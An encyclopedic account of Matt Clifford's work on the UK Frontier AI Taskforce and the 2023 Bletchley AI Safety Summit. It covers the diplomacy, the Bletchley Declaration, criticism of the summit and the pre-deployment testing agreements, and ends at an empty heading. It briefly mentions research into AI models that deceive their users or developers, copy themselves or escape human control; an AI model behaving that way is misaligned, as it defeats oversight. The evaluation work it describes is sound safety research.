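# Matt Clifford, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

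## How Clifford came to the Taskforce and the summit

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who held several posts in UK artificial intelligence (AI) policy from 2023. He is best known for his part in the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the dangers of the most capable AI models, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Clifford and Jonathan Black, a senior civil servant, prepared the summit as the Prime Minister's Representatives. They negotiated with governments and companies on Rishi Sunak's behalf, as a "sherpa" does for a leader before a G7 meeting. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks. A smaller group of governments and companies also agreed on pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its public release.

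At the same time, Clifford was vice-chair of the external advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its purpose was to evaluate the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day, whose abilities even their makers do not fully know before building them. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, with the same chair and board, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Clifford later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Labour government's plan for AI growth and adoption. He joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, in September 2026, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the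 UK’s Sovereign AI*.

### What an investor had to offer

Clifford took degrees at Cambridge and MIT and worked as a consultant at McKinsey. In 2011, at the age of 25, he co-founded Entrepreneur First, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*. The firm finds promising individuals before they have a company, helps them meet a co-founder and settle on an idea, and then helps them raise money. Clifford's website names Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Patrick and John Collison of Stripe, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the firm's backers. After a board meeting of the firm in the summer of 2022, Hoffman turned to Clifford and offered to show him "something cool", according to *Matt Clifford*, a profile for the Observer (Clarke, 2025). Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

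The case for bringing such a person into government was that private companies held much of the knowledge about frontier AI. Governments had built nuclear weapons themselves, so their officials could watch the technology develop from the inside, whereas private companies were building frontier AI. Clifford observed in TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) that governments had protocols for talking to one another but, until 2023, had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. He was on first-name terms with the people who ran the leading firms. Shortly before the summit, he had argued in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that the private sector had dominated AI more than any other strategically important technology in 200 years, and that governments lacked the skills and infrastructure to judge the results. Ian Hogarth, who became the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, wrote in the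 first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that he had found one frontier AI researcher on the staff of DSIT, for example, with three years' experience.

The same connections were also a difficulty, because Hassabis backed Clifford's firm and ran one of the three companies whose models the government most wanted to examine. Clifford discussed his incentives on 8 November 2023, when he gave evidence to MPs for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. He said people had often asked him why an entrepreneur would stress safety rather than innovation, and his answer was that people will only adopt AI that is safe. He wanted scrutiny to focus on the handful of companies that build very powerful models, so that small firms using those models could get on with their work, and he denied that this was regulatory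 capture. His position is reasonable, but it also suits someone whose living comes from start-ups, most of which will never train a frontier model.

### Spring 2023: adviser without a post

Sunak's government first promised a taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security policy. It announced the funding on 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The new body was to be called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on massive data sets and can then serve many purposes. The £100 million came on top of about £900 million for computing power. Ministers modelled the team on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, then Michelle Donelan.

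Safety was only part of the plan at this stage. The government meant to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It talked about "sovereign" capability, productivity and the health service. It wanted reliable systems largely because people would otherwise not trust and use them.

The April announcement is also the first official record of Clifford's involvement. It said he would advise the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on the Taskforce's development until a permanent chair was appointed later in the summer. This is consistent with TIME's statement that he "helped design" the body that spring, but it doesn't show how much he contributed. Ministers had settled the budget, the model and the reporting line by the day they named him, so if he shaped any of those, he did so earlier and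 without a public title. DSIT's later list of his appointments, the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, doesn't include this advisory work. The attendance list for a ministerial roundtable with AI businesses on 2 June still gave his name as "Matt Clifford, ARIA" (UK government, 2023).

By then the emphasis was moving towards risk. On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, who was Technology Secretary for part of that year, met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of dangers from disinformation to "existential threats", and a promise by the three executives to work closely with the Taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised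 his visitors by turning to the risks, invited them to a summit, and got each of them to agree to let his officials examine new models before release. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak also asked why the executives had signed a statement ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but that statement came out only the following week. Either Sunak knew of it early or someone has conflated two conversations.

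### The television interview

On 5 June Clifford discussed that statement on TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) quoted him at length. He distinguished near-term risks from existential risk. He called the near-term risks "actually pretty scary", because people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyber-attacks. Existential risk, he said, was about what happens after humans create "a new species", an intelligence greater than their own. He put a two-year timescale for machines to overtake human intelligence at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

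The interviewer then asked Clifford what percentage chance he gave to AI wiping out humanity. "I think it is not zero," he replied. Returning to weapons, he said the models he expected in two years could bring threats "that could kill many humans – not all humans". He added that nobody yet knew how to control these models, and he called for global regulation.

Newspapers simplified what Clifford had said. The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) opened by saying that AI systems were "on track" to become powerful enough to kill many humans. Clifford had described this as a possibility, through biological and cyber weapons. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* erred in the other direction, leaving out his "not" and reporting that he put the chance of extinction at "zero". Clifford objected that the headlines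 did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. On Twitter, as Verdict quoted him, he wrote that the short- and long-term risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here".

He had a point about the tone, but "kill many humans" and "two years' time" both come from a single sentence of his, and he retracted neither. He made a firmer correction in November, without presenting it as one, when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from existing models was "relatively low" and that it was an open question whether a model could help somebody plan a biological attack from end to end. This was much more cautious than what he had told viewers about what people could do with AI "today".

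### A summit, a chair and two representatives

Two days after the interview, on 7 June, Sunak announced during a visit to Washington that Britain would host a summit that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave its purpose as agreeing safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. The interview can hardly have prompted the summit if Sunak had already invited the company heads in May. The following week he announced that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. As TIME reported, his own staff did not yet know what the phrase covered, including whether it covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever holds them run and alter it.

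The government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce on 18 June. Like Clifford, he was an investor. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and his main task for the coming months was safety research in the run-up to the summit. The public-service pilots of April were now less prominent. Hogarth also agreed to measures to avoid conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

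Clifford's advisory role was to last only until the Taskforce had a chair, so by the terms of the April announcement it ended at this point. On 10 August, ministers gave him a larger role, naming him and Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives in the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Their job was "rallying" the leading AI nations, companies and experts. The government called Clifford "one of the only private sector representatives" ever to take on such diplomatic work, and noted that he would do it separately from chairing ARIA. The announcement does not mention his investments, whereas Hogarth's had specified divestments.

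Clifford knew the technology and the companies. Black supplied most of what he lacked, including knowledge of how a group of governments arrives at a text that all of them can sign. Black had been the Prime Minister's sherpa for the G7 and G20 and a Deputy National Security Adviser from 2019 to 2022, which included Britain's G7 presidency. Before that, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black*, he was one of the principal Brexit negotiators, and earlier still he worked at the Treasury as private secretary to two Chancellors and press secretary to a third. In August 2023 he held the Heywood Fellowship at Oxford, which gives a senior civil servant time away from government to think about policy. The Blavatnik School announced that he would study the overlap between economic prosperity and national security, including science and technology. Clifford later told the Science,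 Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had "hauled in" both of them from outside, though Black was only on leave from the civil service.

Formal talks with other countries began on 4 September. Three days later the government renamed Hogarth's team the Frontier AI Taskforce, in recognition of its work on risk from the most advanced systems, and Hogarth announced an advisory board of AI researchers, security officials and a senior doctor. Clifford became the board's vice-chair, which made him the only person with a named role in both the Taskforce and the summit. He was appointed "to unite the Taskforce’s work with preparations for the Summit", according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September.

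### Who answered to whom

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The Taskforce followed the same financial rules as the rest of DSIT, though Hogarth liked to describe it as a start-up inside government. The Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was its accounting officer, responsible for how public money was spent. Treasury controls applied, and DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce. Neither of Clifford's posts gave him charge of its £100 million. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the money was due to last through that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to keep funding at the same level to the end of the decade.

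Ollie Ilott ran the Taskforce day to day as its director. He came from Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. His civil servants worked beside the researchers and reported through a senior DSIT official to the Permanent Secretary. Mian was responsible for digital technologies across the department, and his evidence to MPs covered the institute, the regulators and the plans for legislation. Clifford left those questions largely to him.

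Clifford and Black's position was less clear. Their title tied them to the Prime Minister, but DSIT housed the summit team and lists Clifford's post among its own appointments. Sunak also had his own AI adviser in Downing Street, Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who has since become director of the AI Security Institute. De Zoete's official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says he led the country's AI policy in those years, and that this work included the founding of the institute and the Bletchley summit. TIME credits Clifford with leading the negotiations at the summit and helping to design the Taskforce. Both claims can be true, since running a strategy from Downing Street is different from agreeing a text with foreign governments. But biographies and magazine profiles emphasise their subjects' contributions, so anyone who reads only Clifford's will underestimate how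 many people were involved.

Sources also differ on the dates of his service. DSIT's register lists him as Prime Minister's Representative from 1 August to 2 November 2023, the summit's closing day. Clifford told MPs on Wednesday 8 November that he had landed in the department ten weeks earlier, which would be the end of August, and that "Friday is my last day", which would be 10 November. He stayed on after the summit to hand over to the French negotiating team, whose country was to host a later one, and he left the hearing to catch a train and do so. When Dawn Butler, a member of the committee, asked why he was not going to work for the new institute, he said that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He was returning to Entrepreneur First, but he still chaired ARIA. The register also lists him on the institute's board from 3 November, though it omits his seat on the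 Taskforce's board.

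## Negotiating the Bletchley summit

Formal talks began on 4 September 2023, which gave Clifford and Black just over eight weeks before the summit opened. Clifford explained the hurry to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and its competitors to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion each. More money had so far produced more capable models, though not in predictable ways, and by default almost anyone would be able to use them.

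The first figure was a rumour and the second a forecast, but his argument holds even if both are inexact, because it depends only on a large jump in spending within about a year and on governments not yet having discussed what to do about it.

### Five objectives and about a hundred seats

The UK government published five objectives on the day the talks began. It wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and agree how to keep working together. It also wanted to settle what individual organisations should do to make their models safer, and where countries could collaborate on research, such as evaluating what models can do. The fifth objective was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. None of these required a country to change its laws, which must have made it easier to agree quickly.

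The UK government narrowed the subject further in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit would concentrate on misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber-attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that do not share human values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to each country's own policies and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

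The organisers planned for about 100 participants. Clifford said this was because Bletchley Park is small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). For everyone else there were four preparatory events in October, at the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, and a question-and-answer session with Clifford on X.

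The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are on the list.

All delegates would attend the first day, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They would first discuss four groups of risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society, including bias and election disruption. They would then discuss what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should each do. This agenda was wider than the government's introduction had suggested.

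On day two, Donelan, the Technology Secretary, chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries while Sunak met a smaller group that the government called "like-minded". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, together with the leading AI companies. Clifford said the organisers had invited seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and had added the French start-up Mistral, for its work on open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. The smaller group agreed on pre-deployment testing.

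### Bringing China in

Clifford told MPs he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government" over the summer, and some "track 2" work, meaning unofficial dialogue. Beijing accepted the invitation, but Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, still considered a late withdrawal possible. On 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. A day later Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such barriers.

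The invitation to China also met opposition at home. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider it and work with allies instead. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that other British politicians asked whether a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology. Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October that no strategy for AI could be serious unless it at least tried to involve all the leading AI powers.

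Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended and shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, at the opening session. He defended the open release of AI models and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". In an interview for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security interpreted these remarks as hints of tension with Washington.

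Wu appeared to be absent on the second day. He was not in the official photograph, and Britain did not list China among the like-minded participants. Sunak did not directly answer a journalist who asked why he had excluded China. On Friday, Wu's ministry told Reuters that he had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday, but it would not explain why China had not joined the agreement on testing models. A British spokesperson declined to comment on any country's participation.

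Clifford told MPs the following week that Wu had been in Donelan's session and that the organisers had never meant to invite him to Sunak's. He said there was "no disagreement", only "a jurisdictional issue": Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so there was little point in negotiating one testing arrangement for both. The programme had announced two parallel sessions more than two weeks before the summit, which supports his account of the timing, but explaining this on Thursday would have prevented the confusion.

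Jurisdiction explains only part of the guest list, though. Western AI companies also had customers in Brazil and India, which were both at Bletchley but not in Sunak's session. Clifford also mentioned "aligned values" and long-standing cooperation on security, which fit the list much better. Governments were going to test models using what they knew about the most serious biological and cyber threats, and it was reasonable to do that only with allies. The guest list was also a choice about whom to trust, as Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, more or less admitted on television during the summit.

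Drexel thought it would be a mistake to conclude that the two powers were coming together on AI. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied that Washington and Moscow had cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while relations between them were bad. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, called the invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He pointed out that Chinese leaders had since praised Bletchley repeatedly, and that senior officials were calling for measures to prevent loss of human control. Chinese concern about AI predated the summit, which probably gave it some official standing. Henshall noted that several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a call for tighter regulation the week before.

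### What 28 countries signed

Clifford told MPs that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They ended up with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through people's failure to control systems that depart from human intentions. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, accepting that these would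 differ between countries.

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction, even though the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly ranked AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war in May 2023. Clifford was proud that the countries had agreed on what frontier AI is, a contentious question before the talks. He conceded that the drafters had to keep the text "relatively high-level".

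When Dawn Butler asked him whether the Declaration was binding, he replied that it was a communiqué, a public statement that created no formal obligations. Some participants had wanted more, and the Chair's Summary lists ideas that they put off to later summits. These included turning voluntary commitments into law; presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, at least above some level of capability; and having governments test models early in training, well before release. Clifford and Black were able to get China and the United States to sign the same text in eight weeks because it required so little of either.

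### The science report

The ministers in Donelan's session agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead it, and the participating countries would nominate experts to advise him. The report would summarise existing research without making recommendations. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The MP Aaron Bell worried that 28 countries would take so long to agree on a text that it would immediately be out of date. Clifford answered that this was why the next summit would be held after six months instead of twelve, and said Bengio had accepted the deadline.

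Bengio met it, publishing an interim report for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and a full one in 2025. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and, as originally planned, it makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts had full discretion over the content. This largely resolves Bell's worry about agreement between governments. The secretariat sits inside the AI Security Institute, so Britain still does much of the work.

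This has kept closer to its original purpose than anything else the countries agreed at Bletchley. Its weakness is political. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, as Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) points out, and many of the companies whose models the experts describe are American.

### From "safety" to "impact"

Clifford counted the follow-on summits as an achievement in themselves, because they would give governments regular chances to check whether they were living up to the Declaration. South Korea would co-host a small, partly virtual one within six months, and France would host a full one about a year after Bletchley. Bell asked whether these would still be about safety. Clifford said that was up to the hosts, though both had accepted on the understanding that they were hosting "the AI safety summit".

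The next hosts soon used their freedom to broaden the agenda. In Seoul, President Yoon Suk Yeol added "innovation" and "inclusivity". CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, but credited the meeting with a solid result, an agreement by ten countries and the EU to link their AI safety institutes in a network. France named its early 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and French officials told CSIS beforehand that safety would be one of five topics.

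The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, arguing that it would slow innovation and did too little on security, according to CEPA's *AI Summitry*. Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Its final declaration was endorsed by 91 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and CEPA reports that it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, with prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as its two priorities, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

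The summit series has lasted, but its focus on safety was already weakening at the second meeting, even though Emran Mian of DSIT had told MPs that Britain "set a lot of the tram lines" by hosting first. Chatham House now expects progress to come from smaller meetings of experts or regional groups, because the main summits have too many participants and aims. Clifford made a similar case for a short guest list in 2023.

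### What Clifford considered unsettled

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked which points had been hardest to agree on. Clifford would not describe the negotiations, but he named three questions that remained open.

One issue was whether developers should release powerful models as open source, so that anyone can run and modify them. Supporters argue that this makes the models transparent and stops a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents answer that a developer can't take back a dangerous model after releasing it. Clifford expected this to be one of the hardest issues for policymakers, and Wu had already shown China's position in a speech.

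Governments also disagreed about how widely to define safety, particularly whether discrimination and unequal economic effects belonged in the same category as biological weapons. Clifford accepted that bias is a safety risk, and he rejected the usual division between short-term and long-term dangers because the models he worried about were perhaps a year away.

He put the last question, crudely by his own account, as one of "AI takers and AI makers". Every company that could afford to train the largest models was in the United States, China or London. The question was whether so few companies should have the models if they were as powerful as their makers claimed, and where that left poorer countries. At the summit Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Training one of the models that Clifford expected in 2024 would cost several times as much, so the money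 could hardly pay for African countries to train such models themselves.

### The critics and the replies

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations told Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most, while a few corporations tried to shape the rules.

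Mian told MPs that the press had "massively oversold" the division between groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with existential risk, and that the civil society organisations at Bletchley did not all belong to either camp. The guest list supports this. It includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work on present harms, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which are best known for warning about extinction. But the letter was also about workers, and Mian had no answer to the absence of trade unions from the list.

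A small venue was not the whole reason either. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes how the Delhi summit was open to the public and recorded 600,000 participants, yet its organisers still kept civil society groups out of the main discussions.

The letter's other complaint was that the summit dwelt on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI, as quoted by UNI Global Union, when AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired. Clifford replied that one roundtable had dealt with bias and social harms, and that the Taskforce had given a demonstration on the subject. This is true, but that was one of four risk roundtables, and he told the same hearing that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". The better defence is that other international bodies were already working on bias and none had taken on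 catastrophic risk. The critics gained little when later hosts moved away from safety. Alanoca and Okolo find that the summits turned towards innovation and national champions, and that sessions on solidarity and social impact, which were never central, have now been sidelined altogether.

Some commentators also saw regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Clifford replied that scrutiny fell on the largest companies and spared small firms. That answers the fear that safety rules would crush start-ups, but not the open letter's suspicion that the companies were influencing which dangers governments worried about and what governments would ask of them. Nine of those companies sat in the session where participants agreed how governments would test their models, and they accepted only terms from which they could withdraw. Such influence doesn't prove capture,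 though Clifford's argument about small firms doesn't rule it out.

MPs pressed hardest on legislation. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the King's Speech, the day before the hearing, did not include one. Mian said that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, and Mian did not know. Clark said it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI had changed so much and no regulator's powers needed adjusting. Mian pointed to recent and pending laws on online safety, digital markets and data protection. Parliament was updating some regulators' powers through these laws, but they did not show that anyone had checked whether other regulators' powers were adequate.

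Clifford gave a better answer. He argued that outside frontier AI, the technology changes the scale of a problem more than its nature. People could already fake a photograph of an MP, so regulators mostly needed staff and skills. He made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where he relied on the new institute, but the institute had no legal power to demand a model from anyone. Mian argued that the government first had to learn how to assess these models, which is a fair reason to delay legislation. The government had also just heard from several participants at its own summit that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law.

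## How the Taskforce's research served the summit, and what became of the testing agreement

The institute Clifford was relying on was six days old when he gave his evidence. It had inherited its researchers, advisory board and dealings with AI companies from the Taskforce, which had spent September and October preparing for the summit. How well the institute could test frontier models depended on what Hogarth's team had built in those two months and on what the companies would let it see.

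### Clifford's seat on the board

In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth cited Clifford's appointment as vice-chair of the advisory board as evidence that the researchers and the diplomats were working together, writing that it "demonstrates the level of coordination" across the government's work on frontier AI. The board included two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had once led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend. Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, knew how AI was reaching front-line services.

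Clifford's appointment to the board shows that somebody wanted coordination, but not how much took place. Any claim that he directed the Taskforce's research is a guess. Hogarth's two progress reports that autumn don't mention how often the board met or any decision that Clifford took there. Clifford didn't mention his board role to MPs either. When Dawn Butler asked whether he would like to work for the new institute, whose board he was on, he said he would support it in whatever way it asked.

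The board did contribute one thing to the summit. Emran Mian said at that hearing that the government had got to know Bengio through the board, and Bengio then agreed to lead the "State of the Science" report (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Mian credited Hogarth with assembling the board.

The everyday links between the Taskforce and the summit team probably mattered more. They worked in the same department, and Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report that by late October they had visited or held senior-level talks with more than 30 countries. That is more countries than attended the Bletchley summit.

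### What the researchers had ready

Hogarth measured his progress by the team's combined years of experience. In June the department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had put his PhD on hold to join. The team had 50 years of experience by 7 September and 150 by 30 October. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, keeping his university post. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, came from Humane Intelligence.

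This count is generous, because 30 people with five years each give the same total as six professors with 25 each. The total does show that the Taskforce could recruit, which Hogarth called its hardest problem, since it couldn't match what companies paid, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the research.

The Taskforce got much of its expertise from 11 partner organisations. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and Apollo Research on models that deceive their users or developers. The Collective Intelligence Project sent its two co-founders to help design tests of social effects. Mian told MPs that some of the partners were quite small and that the Taskforce was "definitely relying on" them. Hogarth seems to have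 had little choice, since he was appointed less than five months before the summit.

The Taskforce's research led to four ten-minute demonstrations, on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Each of the first day's roundtables on risk opened with one of them. Hogarth had hoped that they would be the most compelling presentations of frontier AI risk that any government had given, and that they would persuade people of the need for coordinated action.

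Clifford described one of them to MPs. The researchers asked a model for advice and varied the cues about the social class of the person asking. When the cues suggested that the person was working class, the model gave less ambitious advice. If the rest of the request stays the same, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the cue. But a model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers have to repeat the comparison many times to measure the effect. Clifford gave no figures and didn't name the model.

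The example was still well chosen, because a user could hardly discover this bias alone when each person sees only the answer to their own version of the question. Clifford said the current model already behaved this way, and that whether to call it a safety problem was "semantics". He said most people in the room felt developers needed to deal with it in the next generation of models.

When Butler asked whether the institute was fully up and running, Mian first said that in many ways it was. Pressed further, he said, "I would not say that it is fully operational." He also admitted that much of the work shown at Bletchley had not been through peer review or the full scientific scrutiny that the institute's own researchers would want. When Butler asked to see the presentations, he promised only to come back with a response.

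Mian said the results had started a discussion among ministers, and unreviewed results are good enough for that. The results could not have changed the Bletchley Declaration, because the government published it on the day of the demonstrations.

### What "access" came to mean

Researchers can run a demonstration like the one on social class with a publicly available chatbot, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. As the summit approached, the government described that cooperation in more modest terms.

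In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised "early or priority access", but nobody had defined the phrase. By September Hogarth was writing about "deep model access", which would leave his researchers unconstrained in their evaluations. He wanted them to have the same resources as the companies' own researchers, including computing power for fine-tuning and interpretability research, which both go well beyond asking a model questions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

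At the end of October the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure access. On 8 November Clifford told MPs that officials were negotiating agreements with the three companies, and that these were "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Elsewhere in the hearing he mentioned agreements the government already had, so the two sides had presumably settled some terms.

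One of those terms was "logging-free access". The MP Stephen Metcalfe had asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests. Clifford explained that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next, but that companies could use what people typed to train later models. Under logging-free access, they would not do this with the government's inputs. This helps protect sensitive information that testers may have to type in when checking whether a model would help with a biological attack. It also stops a developer from training its next model on the test questions.

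Clifford's general principle was that governments should, at a minimum, be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If a company plans to offer a chatbot, officials should test the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, officials should test it with fine-tuning, because a malicious customer could use fine-tuning to change its behaviour. If the company plans to release the whole model as open source, officials need the whole model. The government was not asking the three companies for the weights "at this stage" because, he said, the testing he had described didn't require them.

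This was much less than Hogarth had announced in September. Testing a model without internal access is a sensible way to find out what an ordinary customer could do with it, but someone who steals the weights can use the model directly and alter it at will. A model with safeguards may also refuse a dangerous request, and the tester can't always tell whether it would have been able to answer. Interpretability work needs internal access too, and it might help show whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave the same way elsewhere.

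The companies had a fair reason not to share the weights, since every extra copy could be stolen and a government team a few months old was not an obvious place to keep one. Intermediate arrangements were also possible, such as letting testers use a version without safeguards that ran on the company's own computers. Clifford didn't discuss these, but they became important later.

### The nine-company agreement

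At the close of the summit, Sunak announced an agreement that extended the idea from three companies to the nine in his second-day session. Clifford said the companies agreed to work with governments, including their national security agencies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. He hoped that any company building close to the frontier would eventually join.

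Clifford gave MPs two reasons why the companies' own tests were not enough. First, private firms did not know what governments knew about the worst cyber and biological threats, so they couldn't test for them properly. Second, competition left them less time to test than before. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, which Clifford thought responsible, but it had no serious competitor then. With rivals about to release similar models, a company would lose a month of sales for every month it spent testing.

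The second reason is also the best argument against relying on a voluntary agreement, because a company under that much pressure to release will be tempted to skip the government's tests as well. Clifford acknowledged the risk, telling Butler, "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," though he believed the companies had entered into it in good faith.

He was less clear about how much the companies had promised Britain in particular. They had agreed to work with "Governments", but by his account they had not promised to show every model to every government present. A company that let only American officials test a model could argue that it had kept the agreement.

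### The first tests

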